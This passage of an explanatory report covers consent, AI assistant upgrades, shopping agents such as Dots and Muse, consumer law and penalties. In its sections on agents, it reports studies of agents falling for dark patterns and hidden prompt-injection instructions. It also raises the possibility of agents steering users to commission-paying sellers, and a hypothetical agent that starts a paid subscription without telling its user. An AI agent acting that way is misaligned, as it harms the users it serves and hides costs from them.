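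The cookie research is more ambiguous. Farronato and colleagues found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner had no dark pattern. Some will have been happy to share their data, and others just wanted to read the page. A neutral banner removes the website's influence on the choice without making people more interested in it.

### Bad screens and too many decisions

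Critics and defenders of consent are partly talking about different failures. One is a bad interface, such as a hidden "Decline" button, a misleading renewal notice or an off switch that also disables the spelling checker. Regulators can do a lot about this by requiring equally visible buttons, a notice that mentions the plan without AI, and a separate switch for the assistant. The experiments suggest that these changes would alter many people's choices.

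The other failure is that people have too many decisions to make, or decisions too complex to make well. Better-designed screens help much less with this. Even with an honest notice about AI training, the reader still has to predict what a company might do with their messages in five years. Someone who has forgotten a subscription will not see its cancellation page, however good it is.

Better consent screens can mostly solve problems with the price of an AI upgrade, because the price is a single number that people understand and need to consider only when they sign up, when it changes and when the contract renews. Whether to let an assistant read private messages is a harder decision, because the consequences are uncertain and may affect the people who wrote the messages. Whether to have an assistant at all is an easy question, but a person may have to answer it separately for their phone,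 browser, office suite, messaging app and television, so it falls somewhere between the other two.

Fixing bad interfaces can increase the number of decisions users face. If the law required a pop-up for every AI feature, each request might be clear and fair, but users would soon click through them without reading. Sometimes it is better to ask less often. A company could ask once about all its AI features and remember the answer, as Mozilla does with Firefox's single switch. That switch works only in Firefox, though, so a person who wants no AI in ten products still has to find ten settings, if they exist. People might also delegate some choices to an AI agent, or lawmakers might set limits that apply whatever users agree to.

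## What does consent mean when the assistant acts for the user?

People who use an AI agent consent mostly in advance to actions they may never see. The contracts the agent makes will usually bind them. But no court appears to have decided whether a seller has informed a customer if only the customer's agent read the terms, and few rules cover who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

### What agents can do, and what they ask first

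Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own agents, called Dots, later that month. Dots were at first limited to ChatGPT's Pro plan, but in December OpenAI added them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). In its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a dot could notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, if the user approves, request a refund.

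A dot has its own web browser on OpenAI's computers, so it can keep working after the user closes the app. By default, it asks before opening a new site. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users can instead let ChatGPT check each address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or they can allow every site, which the company does not recommend. Since 2 December, dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves a login once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Users must still take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money.

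Buying something requires a further approval from the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service, so far available only to American users, that requires a security check for every purchase. The user sees the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with, for instance, a fingerprint. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes OpenAI's plan to relax this requirement by letting users "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time.

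Muse, which reached the UK in November, has similar controls. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. Users can also let Muse read their email without letting it send any. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) explains that a second agent, Sentinel, helps stop Muse from doing things the user has not approved.

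### Three things to agree to

These settings involve three different kinds of consent:

1. Consent to having the agent at all, such as installing Muse or opening a dot.
2. Consent to its standing authority, such as letting it read a mailbox or stay signed in to a shop.
3. Consent to a particular act, such as paying £60 for these shoes from this seller.

A person can give one of these consents without the others. OpenAI switches dots on by default for companies with its Enterprise plan, so an employee may have an agent without asking for one and still refuse to connect a calendar to it. Someone else may gladly install an agent but never mean for it to answer their landlord.

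Approving each act protects users best, because they can judge a specific act just before it happens. They still have to check the details carefully. GeekRadar points out that an order for the wrong shoe size can show a plausible total. Approving every act is also tiresome, and confirming thirty steps to book a train ticket may be no easier than booking it without the assistant.

Companies therefore offer standing permissions. Anthropic lets users of its browser agent approve a single action or always allow actions on a particular website. OpenAI's settings for connected apps range from asking every time to allowing all actions. A standing permission saves effort, but the user has to predict what the agent will do with it. People make this kind of decision badly even with ordinary privacy notices.

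Consent can also be harder to withdraw than it was to give. Changing an app's permission in ChatGPT does not disconnect the account. According to Xcelcor, users cannot currently view or delete a dot's individual memories, and turning memory off in ChatGPT does not erase what the dot already has. A user who decides that the agent should not have read their medical emails can stop it from reading more, but may not be able to delete what it has stored from them.

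### When an early click covers later abilities

Agents gain abilities quickly. In July 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser worked only on public web pages. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and that a task would stop if it needed either. Within five months, the browser could do both for some users.

OpenAI added separate approvals for signing in and for paying, rather than treating people's acceptance of the July browser as permission to shop. Companies should widen an agent's powers this way. The risk comes from broad permissions the user has already given.

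For some connected apps, users can answer an approval request with "Always allow". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* defines this as allowing "supported future actions" without repeated prompts. Suppose Maya chooses it in March for a calendar app, when the agent can only read her calendar and add appointments. In June an update lets the agent invite other people to meetings. OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether Maya's March choice covers invitations. It does say that "Always allow" is unavailable for actions that need additional safety review, so she might still get a prompt. That would depend on how OpenAI classifies invitations, not on anything she decided.

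The EU Digital Content Directive's rules on changing a service limit when a provider may add the feature, but they do not cover whether an old permission extends to a new power. Data protection law is more helpful where the company relies on consent, because that consent must be specific. For example, a user who lets an agent read a calendar has not thereby agreed to let it send the details to other people.

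In the United States, Maya could cite *Badie v. Bank of America* to argue that a general permission does not cover powers she could not have expected. She might lose, because inviting people to meetings is fairly predictable for a calendar agent. She would have a much better case if the update let the agent pay for a meeting room.

### Busch's argument about people at screens

In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the German law professor Christoph Busch (2026) argues that EU consumer law rests on an obvious but rarely stated assumption that the buyer is a human being, usually clicking through a web page. The paper examines what happens when that is no longer true. The think tank CERRE published it with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are Busch's own.

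Busch's clearest example is the payment button. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online seller must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, normally by pressing a button with words such as "order with obligation to pay". If the seller fails to do this, the consumer is not bound. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a case about a hotel booking, the Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, however clear the rest of the page is. Busch says it is unclear whether an agent can acknowledge the obligation for its user or whether the user must confirm separately.

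His second example is disclosure. EU law makes sellers give buyers long lists of information before a sale, and most buyers ignore them. An agent can read all of it and pick out what matters to its user. Busch therefore thinks that sellers may need to supply agents with more information, in a machine-readable form. This could answer much of the criticism of mandatory disclosure, but only if the agent tells the user about the important parts, such as the return policy.

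The third is the right to withdraw from an online contract, usually within 14 days. Since June 2026, sellers have had to provide an online withdrawal function, in effect a button. Some agents open web pages and click as people do, so they can find the button. Others exchange data directly with the seller's system through an application programming interface (API), without loading a web page. Busch calls compliance with rules about buttons "structurally impossible" in such a sale. He suggests that sellers might have to provide a withdrawal API alongside the button.

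He is right that an agent cannot press a button that does not exist, but the Directive refers to "a button or a similar function", so a court could perhaps accept an equivalent message between programs. Until one does, the uncertainty about payment is mainly the seller's problem, because a buyer who has not acknowledged the obligation to pay is not bound. The buyer is more exposed on disclosure and withdrawal, because somebody who never learns that an order can be cancelled is likely to let the 14 days pass.

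Busch would keep existing law, but he thinks detailed rules on button text and font size will matter less, and the requirements of genuine consent and fair treatment will matter more. He would also distinguish agents whose users confirm each transaction from agents that buy on their own within set limits. The second group would need stronger built-in safeguards, such as a compulsory human check above a certain price. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act takes up some of these questions.

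### Contracts that programs make

American legislators dealt with part of the problem before modern AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

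The drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a stock system that orders more paper when the shelf is nearly empty. Their official commentary compared such software to a tool, whose user is responsible for the results. They foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and left the courts to adapt the definition. An AI agent that turns "find me something nice for Mum" into an order for a €90 orchid is much closer to an autonomous program than to a stock system.

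The Uniform Act also has a rule about mistakes made while dealing with a seller's program. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 can undo the order if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the shopper reports it promptly. But the mistake must be the shopper's own, so the rule does not clearly apply if the shopper's assistant types 11.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, comes closer to addressing the problem. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

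Under that article, a shop that receives an agent's order for 100 kettles to a private flat should probably query it. But if the agent orders one kettle in the wrong colour, the shop has no reason to suspect anything, so the buyer would be bound, subject to any right of return. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Busch reports that a European Commission expert group is preparing model contract terms that will draw on the model law.

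Courts have little experience with such mistakes. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two companies' programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer had known and intended when writing the software, and refused to treat the contracts as void for mistake. That test works for a program with fixed rules but is hard to apply to an AI agent, because nobody wrote down in advance which orchid it would buy.

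These rules mainly concern whether a contract exists and do not settle whether the seller has met the extra conditions of consumer law. In the United States, for example, a contract can be validly made even if the seller has not obtained the express informed consent that the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires before a recurring charge.

### A business answers for its agent

The British regulator, the CMA, has been clearer about agents that act for sellers. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) holds businesses as responsible for their agents as for their staff. It calls on them to test agents before using them, have people check the agents' decisions regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. If an agent that handles refunds keeps ignoring the company's extended returns policy, the company has to correct the agent and cannot blame the software's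 developer.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

The guidance is much less useful to people whose own agent has made a mistake. Its examples concern agents that a business uses for marketing, refunds, customer service and comparing deals. It does not cover an agent that a company has pushed onto consumers, or who should pay if a consumer's agent buys the wrong thing from another business. OpenAI and Meta are businesses too, and must treat their own British customers fairly. But a dot is supposed to work for the customer even though OpenAI runs it, unlike a shop's employee, who works for the shop.

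The CMA's closest example to a shopping agent is a service that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals. The CMA says such a service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. This could matter for Muse, because Steele reports that Amazon moved to block it from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has restricted agents too. A user who asks for the cheapest headphones should know if the answer leaves out Amazon.

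The CMA also released a research paper on agents and consumers in March, according to the law firm Bristows. One concern in the paper is that agents may steer their users. The company behind an agent can have a financial reason to steer them. For example, Muse is free, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

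A commission does not prove that Meta steers anyone. If every seller paid the same percentage, Meta would have no reason to prefer one seller to another at the same price, but it would gain when people bought more or chose more expensive goods. If only some sellers paid, it would also gain by sending customers to them. Users would struggle to notice either kind of steering. Busch points out that an agent's reasoning is harder to inspect than a search ranking, which is already subject to some transparency rules. He cites model rules from the European Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, that would require providers to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

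When a user approves a purchase that a biased agent selected, the user consents to the purchase but not to how the agent chose it. The approval screen may list the correct item, price and seller, but it does not show the better offer that the agent passed over.

### Agents and dark patterns

Other companies can steer an agent too. Busch thinks agents are probably immune to dark patterns that shame people for refusing, and may be less affected than people by countdown timers and repeated prompts. He calls this benefit plausible but unproven, and two experiments from late 2025 give reason to doubt it.

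*DECEPTICON* (2025) tested agents on 600 artificial tasks and 100 tasks on real websites, each containing a dark pattern. The dark patterns worked on leading agents more than 70% of the time in both sets. They worked on 200 people, who had not been warned about them, 31.0% of the time on the artificial tasks and 33.4% on the real websites. People completed about 81% of the tasks in both sets, so the tasks were not especially hard. Larger models, and models that spent longer reasoning, were more susceptible.

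*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that a single dark pattern worked on agents 41% of the time on average. The agents that performed best at ordinary tasks were the most vulnerable, partly because weaker agents often did not get far enough through a website for the dark pattern to affect them. The results also varied considerably with the combination of agent and underlying model.

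The two averages differ because the researchers used different websites, designs and agents, so neither is a general rate. The comparison with humans is also imperfect, since people may be more careful with their own money. More importantly, today's agents are far more capable than those of 2025, and neither experiment included Dots or Muse. Companies may have trained newer agents to recognise such designs. But both experiments suggest that susceptibility rises with ability, so one cannot assume that greater ability alone has solved the problem.

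Agents also favour some sellers over others without being told to. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had AI models shop in a mock online store and varied the order, prices and labels of the products. A product's position on the page strongly affected how often a model bought it, and different models favoured different positions. The models tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favour those the store endorsed. Microsoft researchers found that agents in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market, usually accepted the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more by answering quickly than by making a better offer.

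Human shoppers also favour the top of a list, but their choices vary, whereas millions of people may use the same agent. A seller who learns which position or phrase makes the agent more likely to pick a product could win business from all of them. Malicious sellers can also hide instructions in a page so that software can read them but people won't notice them, an attack called prompt injection. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that its defences reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it".

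All this weakens the case for using agents to fix the problems with consent. Someone overwhelmed by cookie banners, renewal terms and AI settings might sensibly ask an agent to refuse whatever they do not need, but in the *DECEPTICON* experiment, people who clicked for themselves did better than agents did.

### A free trial that the agent accepts

Suppose Daniel is selling old furniture and asks his agent to remove the background from 40 photos. The agent finds an editing service, starts a 14-day free trial with his stored card and finishes the job in ten minutes. The trial then becomes a $20-a-month subscription, which Daniel notices after three payments.

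He agreed to have the agent and to let it use his card. Whether he agreed to the subscription depends on what he and the agent saw:

| What happened | Did Daniel agree to the subscription? | Who has the weakest case for not paying? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent showed him the trial, the later price and the date, and he approved | Yes | Daniel |
| The seller stated the terms clearly, but the agent asked him only to approve a free trial | He agreed to the trial without knowing of the charge | The agent's provider |
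| The seller stated the terms clearly, and the agent used a standing permission without asking | Only if the permission covered subscriptions | Daniel or the provider, depending on the permission |
| The seller hid the renewal terms, and the agent missed them | No | The seller |

OpenAI's current rules should prevent most of these problems. The company designs ChatGPT to ask before an action that could create a financial commitment, such as starting a free trial that renews as a paid subscription. But an agent could miss this commitment because nothing is due on the day the trial starts. Spending limits may not help either. If OpenAI lets users approve purchases of up to $50 in advance, both the free trial and each later $20 payment fall below the limit.

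In the United States, Daniel and the editing service probably have a contract if the agent's action is attributable to him. The service must still comply with the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. If it stated the terms clearly before taking the card details, it will argue that it did everything required, and that a customer who sends software to read a page should accept the result. That argument is reasonable, especially since the service may not know whether a person or a program is filling in its form.

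Daniel could answer that the Act requires the *consumer's* informed consent, and that he was not informed. If he had sent a human assistant, American law would normally treat him as knowing what the assistant learned on the job. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an authoritative summary of agency law, classes a computer program as a tool, not a legal agent. So it is uncertain whether a court would treat Daniel as knowing what his software had read.

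The service has a much weaker case if it hid the price in small print, because the design would have broken the Act with a human customer too. A newer problem is a page that is clear to people but contains hidden instructions for agents to choose the most expensive plan. The FTC could plausibly call that unfair, since Daniel could hardly have avoided it. Busch sees a gap in EU law, because the rules on dark patterns protect people and have no equivalent for their agents.

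If Daniel lived in the EU, the payment button rule could protect him. The service would have to show that he had acknowledged the obligation to pay. If his agent's click does not count as his acknowledgement, he is not bound and can ask for his money back. If it does count, he may have to rely on his right to withdraw. But under *Sofatutor*, a consumer who was clearly told the terms of a trial normally gets no new right to withdraw when the paid period starts. If a court decided that telling the agent was the same as telling Daniel, his 14 days would run out at about the time of his first payment, before he had any reason to check.

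Britain's planned subscription rules would give Daniel a reminder and a second cooling-off period. But the reminder will probably arrive by email. If the agent also sorts his inbox and files the reminder under promotions, the service will have complied even though Daniel still does not know about the subscription.

His bank may not help. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card payments to $50, but a payment is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Daniel gave the agent his card and received 40 edited photos, so the payment may not qualify. OpenAI says its Wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes, but Daniel's dispute may not be eligible. CBA, an American bankers' association, accepts that agents raise new questions about authorisation and liability.

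Daniel's remaining option is a claim against the agent's provider. He could argue that an agent that starts subscriptions without mentioning the price is defective. The EU's Digital Content Directive would then give him remedies against the provider, but compensation for the $60 depends on national law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software but not purely financial losses like his. In the United States, his claim would depend largely on the provider's terms, which may limit its liability and require arbitration.

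Few people would pursue any of these claims for $60, so in practice Daniel pays unless the editing service refunds him. The provider could prevent the loss most cheaply, by making the agent include the renewal price in every request to start a trial and cancel the trial by default once the job is done. OpenAI already advertises that a dot can catch an unexpected increase in an internet bill. The same ability would let it find an unused $20 subscription long before the third payment.

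## Are penalties large and fast enough to change behaviour?

In Australia and Britain, the maximum penalties easily exceed what a company could gain by misleading people about an AI upgrade. Italian and American law is weaker in some of the cases that matter most. Contested cases take years almost everywhere, and companies often change their designs only in the country where a regulator has intervened.

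### The most a company can be fined

| Jurisdiction | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|
| Australia | A$50 million or three times the benefit from the breach, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine the benefit, it uses 30% of adjusted turnover instead of the second figure. |
| United Kingdom | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, when national authorities act together on a widespread breach | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
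| Italy, acting alone | €10 million |
| United States, under ROSCA | $53,088 per violation (2025 figure) |
| United States, first offence under Section 5 alone | Generally nothing |

The first Australian figure has since doubled to A$100 million, as Gilbert + Tobin's *New $100 million maximum penalty for competition and consumer law contraventions* explains. Katdare, Zotova and Wu's *Double trouble* (HWL Ebsworth, 2026) calculates that the maximum has risen almost a hundredfold in eight years, from A$1.1 million. But it also notes that the latest increase covers only breaches from 28 March 2026, so the Copilot emails of 2024 and 2025 fall under the old limit of A$50 million. That limit had been in place for about two years when Microsoft left the Classic plan out of its emails, so a high maximum is not enough to make a company careful.

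A fine of 10% of worldwide turnover would be about $28 billion for Microsoft, based on its revenue in the year to June 2025. The CMA may not be able to impose such a fine in the Copilot case. The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) says the case rests on older law, and the privacy notice on the CMA's case page refers to the Enterprise Act 2002, under which the CMA has to go to court and cannot obtain fines. However, in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026), Cochrane, the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, counts the Microsoft case among the investigations under the new regime. Either way, the new powers do not cover messages sent before 6 April 2025.

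Italy's €10 million limit on fines looks small for a company of this size. If each subscriber paid €30 a year more, about 330,000 subscribers would cover it in one year.

### What the FTC lost in 2021

For decades the FTC used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows injunctions, to ask federal courts to make companies repay customers. It sued Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans that renewed automatically, with extra charges, unless the borrower opted out. A court ordered Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) lets courts stop a practice but not order repayment.

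The FTC can still seek refunds and penalties when a company breaks certain rules or statutes, including ROSCA, the law on recurring online charges. It got $2.5 billion from Amazon this way. For ordinary deception, the FTC must first win an administrative case, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

This matters for AI upgrades because ROSCA does not clearly require a company to mention a cheaper plan. If the FTC brought a claim like the Australian one as deception alone, it might get an order to write clearer emails but no money. State attorneys general can still often seek penalties under their own laws. Companies also agree to pay in settlements, as Epic Games did in 2022, but a company has less reason to settle if it expects to pay nothing when it loses.

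### The arithmetic of the Copilot case

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty deters if the expected cost of breaking the law exceeds the gain. If a company is certain to be penalised, the total cost only has to be slightly more than its gain. If regulators act in only one case in four, the total cost has to be more than four times the gain.

At yearly-plan prices, the Copilot price increase could have brought Microsoft A$108 million to A$135 million a year from its 2.7 million Australian subscribers. The maximum penalty, at three times that gain, would be A$324 million to A$405 million. If the court imposed the maximum and also ordered full refunds, Microsoft would pay four times what it had gained.

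The gain from the alleged breach must be much smaller, because it comes only from customers who would have switched to Classic if they had received an honest email. Microsoft also has to pay Australia's 10% sales tax and the cost of running the assistant out of the prices it charges.

Nobody has published the share who would have switched. The table shows how the result changes with that share. The figures are based on an average increase of A$45, one year of payments and a single breach, and exclude tax and running costs.

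| Share who would have switched | Gain | Maximum penalty | Chance of enforcement needed to deter, at the maximum | At half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A$12 million | A$50 million | 20% | 33% |
| 20% | A$24 million | A$73 million | 25% | 40% |
| 40% | A$49 million | A$146 million | 25% | 40% |

The last two columns assume that the company also refunds the whole gain. When the share is below about 14%, three times the benefit is less than A$50 million, so the fixed amount is the maximum penalty.

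The maximum penalty could be far higher if the court decided it could not determine the benefit. Maddocks puts Microsoft Australia's annual revenue at about A$9.2 billion, and 30% of that is roughly A$2.8 billion. The 30% applies to adjusted turnover, which is not quite the same as reported revenue, but the gap between the two possible maximums is large enough to give Microsoft a good reason to help the court estimate how many people would have switched. The ACCC also alleges more than one breach, which could raise the combined maximum, but Australian courts try not to punish the same conduct twice and rarely impose anything close to the maximum.

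The chance of enforcement was probably well above 25% for Microsoft in Australia, where it had millions of customers and some of them were discussing the Classic plan on Reddit. It would be much lower for a note-taking app with 20,000 subscribers. It also varies by country; New Zealand's regulator declined to investigate almost identical conduct. An Australian penalty is based on Australian gains, but Microsoft had roughly 89 million consumer subscribers worldwide in mid-2025. Subscribers outside Australia and New Zealand may have had a better chance of learning about Classic, so multiplying the Australian gain by 30 could overstate the worldwide gain.

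The calculation leaves out legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, which make the practice less attractive. It also leaves out the benefit of getting millions of people to use the company's assistant before they try a rival's, which may matter more to an AI company than A$50 a year. With a free assistant, this may be the only benefit, and a court would find it hard to value. A penalty of three times a benefit valued at almost nothing would not deter anyone, so the fixed and turnover-based limits matter more for free products.

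### Amazon's settlement and Prime's revenue

Amazon's subscription revenue was about $44 billion in 2024, most of it presumably from Prime. The $2.5 billion settlement equals about three weeks of that revenue, or 1.4% of the total for 2020 to 2024. These comparisons exaggerate how trivial the settlement is, because most members wanted Prime and the FTC never claimed otherwise.

A more useful figure is the settlement divided by the 35 million people the FTC thought had been affected, which is $71 each. Prime costs $14.99 a month in the United States. If the average affected person paid for five unwanted months, Amazon received slightly more from them than it later paid. If most of them noticed after a month or two, the settlement was several times what they had paid. The available figures do not show which case is closer to the truth. The fees are also only a rough guide to Amazon's gain,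 because members tend to buy more from Amazon and serving them costs money.

In theory, the judge could have imposed a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. For 35 million violations, that would be almost $1.9 trillion. No court would order that much, because the law requires judges to consider factors such as the company's culpability and ability to pay. The judge also ruled that two executives would be personally liable if Amazon was. This may have been a more credible threat, because managers receive only a small part of what their company gains.

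### British fines so far

Cochrane reports that by mid-October 2026 the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers and settled seven. It had imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. None of the settled cases was about an AI assistant, but two of them show how the CMA's fines compare with what customers lost.

The AA, which owns two driving schools, left a compulsory booking fee out of the prices it first showed learners. TLT's *CMA issues first fine for breach of consumer law* says the AA had to pay a £4.2 million fine and refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 people, about £9.50 each. If the refunds equal the AA's gain, it paid 6.5 times that gain in total, which would deter a company that expected enforcement more than 15% of the time. Pinsent Masons notes that the fine was 40% lower because the AA admitted the breach and settled early.

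The other case is closer to a preselected AI plan, because Marks Electrical, an online retailer, had automatically opted customers into paid extras. According to its *Conclusion of CMA Investigation*, it paid a fine of £0.7 million, after a similar discount, and about £0.6 million in redress. If the refunds again equal the gain, it paid only 2.2 times its gain in total, so these payments would deter a company only if it expected enforcement almost half the time. Refunds may understate or overstate what each company earned, but a fine far below 10% of turnover can evidently exceed the gain, though sometimes only barely.

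### How long cases take

| Case | Months from start of conduct to formal action | Months from formal action to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Prime, US | 48, counting from June 2019, when the refund period starts | 27, to settlement |
| Woolworths discounts, Australia | 36 | 26, to a ruling on liability |
| Microsoft Copilot, Australia | 12 | No ruling after 13 |
| Microsoft Copilot, UK | 18 | No finding after 4 |
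| AA driving schools, UK | 7 | 5, to settlement |
| Marks Electrical, UK | 7 | 7, to settlement |

The two short British cases are not quite comparable with the others, because their months are counted from April 2025, when the new regime started, and the practices may be older. The cases were also simpler, since it is easier to see that a price leaves out a compulsory fee than to decide what subscribers would reasonably expect in a renewal notice.

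The Woolworths case is a better guide to how long a contested Australian case takes. The ACCC sued the supermarket chain in September 2024 over discounts it alleged were not genuine. The Federal Court of Australia's page *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) v Woolworths Group Limited* lists the ACCC's closing submissions under 29 April 2026. On 4 December, Taylor (2026) reported in *Woolworths faces penalties over misleading discounts* that the court had found Woolworths in breach. The court has yet to set the penalty. If the Microsoft case moved at the same speed, a ruling on liability would come around the end of 2027, more than three years after the first emails.

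Microsoft extended Copilot from its Australian consumer plans to the rest of the world in only 11 weeks. By the time the ACCC sued, nearly all Australian yearly plans had already come up for renewal at the higher price. By the time a court rules, the product may also have changed so much that the court's description of it is out of date, although a ruling on what a renewal notice must say would still be useful.

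Delay also reduces the penalty's value. A company that could earn 10% a year on its money would need to set aside only about A$55 million today to pay a A$73 million penalty in three years. Regulators can reduce the delay by offering discounts for early settlement, as the CMA does, but then a court may never rule on the disputed point of law.

### Refunds and orders

Refunds compensate customers but are a weak deterrent on their own, because a company that has to return its gain only if caught is no worse off for trying. They can also leave out affected customers, as Microsoft's Australian offer did by covering only those who switched to the Classic plan.

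None of the orders the ACCC seeks would naturally require Microsoft to keep selling a version without Copilot. Similarly, British redress measures can let customers end a contract but not vary it, so they could release someone from a plan with AI but not restore the old plan.

Orders about data can go further. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. A similar order could undo some of what a company gained by letting an assistant read people's files, but it would not remove the assistant from the product.

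### When customers sue for themselves

When the sum at stake is £25 or A$50, private enforcement depends on whether customers can combine their claims. American companies can usually prevent this. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule that would have invalidated the phone company's arbitration clause, which banned class actions.

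Mass arbitration has given customers some of that power back, because the company often has to pay a fee for each claim. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, which meant paying about $9.5 million in fees alone. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after lawyers filed more than 75,000 claims about Alexa. The fees can push a company to settle weak claims as well as strong ones, and arbitration providers have since changed their fees for mass cases. Arbitrators' decisions also set no precedent, so other companies would learn little about the law even from a successful claim over Copilot.

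Australian customers are better placed to sue as a group. In 2023 the High Court struck out a cruise line's ban on class actions as an unfair term. EU countries must let approved consumer organisations sue for redress on behalf of groups. Britain allows opt-out class actions, which include people automatically, only for breaches of competition law. Microsoft faces one such claim for about £1 billion over cloud licensing, but subscribers could not use the same procedure to sue over a misleading renewal notice.

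### Budgets and political direction

The FTC received about $426 million for 2024 to enforce both consumer and competition law across most of the American economy. The Trump administration asked Congress for 10% less for 2026. A case like the one against Amazon takes years of work, so the agency can bring only a few. Penalties go to the Treasury and do not fund later cases.

The FTC has continued to pursue subscription cases under President Trump. He dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, but the agency sued Uber the following month and settled with Amazon in September. Subscription traps annoy voters of every party, but a regulator may find it harder to sustain a case that looks like opposition to AI. According to TLT, the CMA said it was "strongly in favour of AI adoption" when it announced its case against Microsoft.

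Governments can also strengthen the law quickly when household costs become a political issue. Australia's government introduced the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Doubling Penalties for ACCC Enforcement) Bill 2026* on 25 March, and it passed the next day (Parliament of Australia, 2026). The Australian Treasury's *New legislation passes parliament to double penalties for petrol price misconduct* (2026) presented it as a warning to petrol companies, but it also applies to software companies. According to Ashurst, the government considered the old maximum penalties too low to deter misconduct and cited OECD research comparing them with those of other countries. In Britain, Cochrane says the start of new rules on subscription contracts has been brought forward from spring 2027 to January.

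### Do companies change their designs?

Companies change their designs after regulators intervene, often before any fine. The period covered by the Marks Electrical case ended on 17 November 2025, the month the CMA opened its investigation and seven months before the fine. Amazon removed a page of offers from its American cancellation process during the FTC's investigation, before the agency sued. These companies may have had other reasons to act, but the timing suggests that an investigation can change behaviour as much as a penalty can.

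Companies often change their designs only in the region where regulators acted, as Amazon did in 2022 when it introduced two-click cancellation for EU customers only. In January 2022, the French data protection authority announced a €150 million fine against Google because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. It threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay after three months. A daily penalty is useful against a slow company because waiting costs it money. Google started adding a "Reject all" button that April, first in France and then elsewhere in Europe, but not in the United States.

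Some changes spread to other countries. Microsoft's Copilot refund offer also covered New Zealanders. Microsoft started selling its office suites without Teams in Europe in October 2023, during the European Commission's investigation, and did the same in the rest of the world six months later. A company may prefer one worldwide product if separate versions are expensive to maintain or confuse its customers.

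Commercial pressure can work faster than penalties. In November 2026 Microsoft again postponed a plan to switch on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business subscriptions sold through its partners (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*). Microsoft said it had listened to the partners' feedback, though it still expects to make the change in early 2027. Partners have influence because they sell Microsoft's products and can complain together, whereas a household with a Family plan has almost none.

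The CMA has also tried acting before a launch. Meta told the regulator in advance that it would release its AI agent, Muse, in Britain, and the two held talks for several weeks. The CMA (2026) says Meta then made its terms fairer, so British users had the better terms from the launch on 24 November. The CMA did not say which terms had changed or whether users in other countries would benefit. It is still examining how Muse works in practice, and redesigning the agent would cost Meta much more than rewriting the terms.

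## What would rules that do not depend on consent look like?

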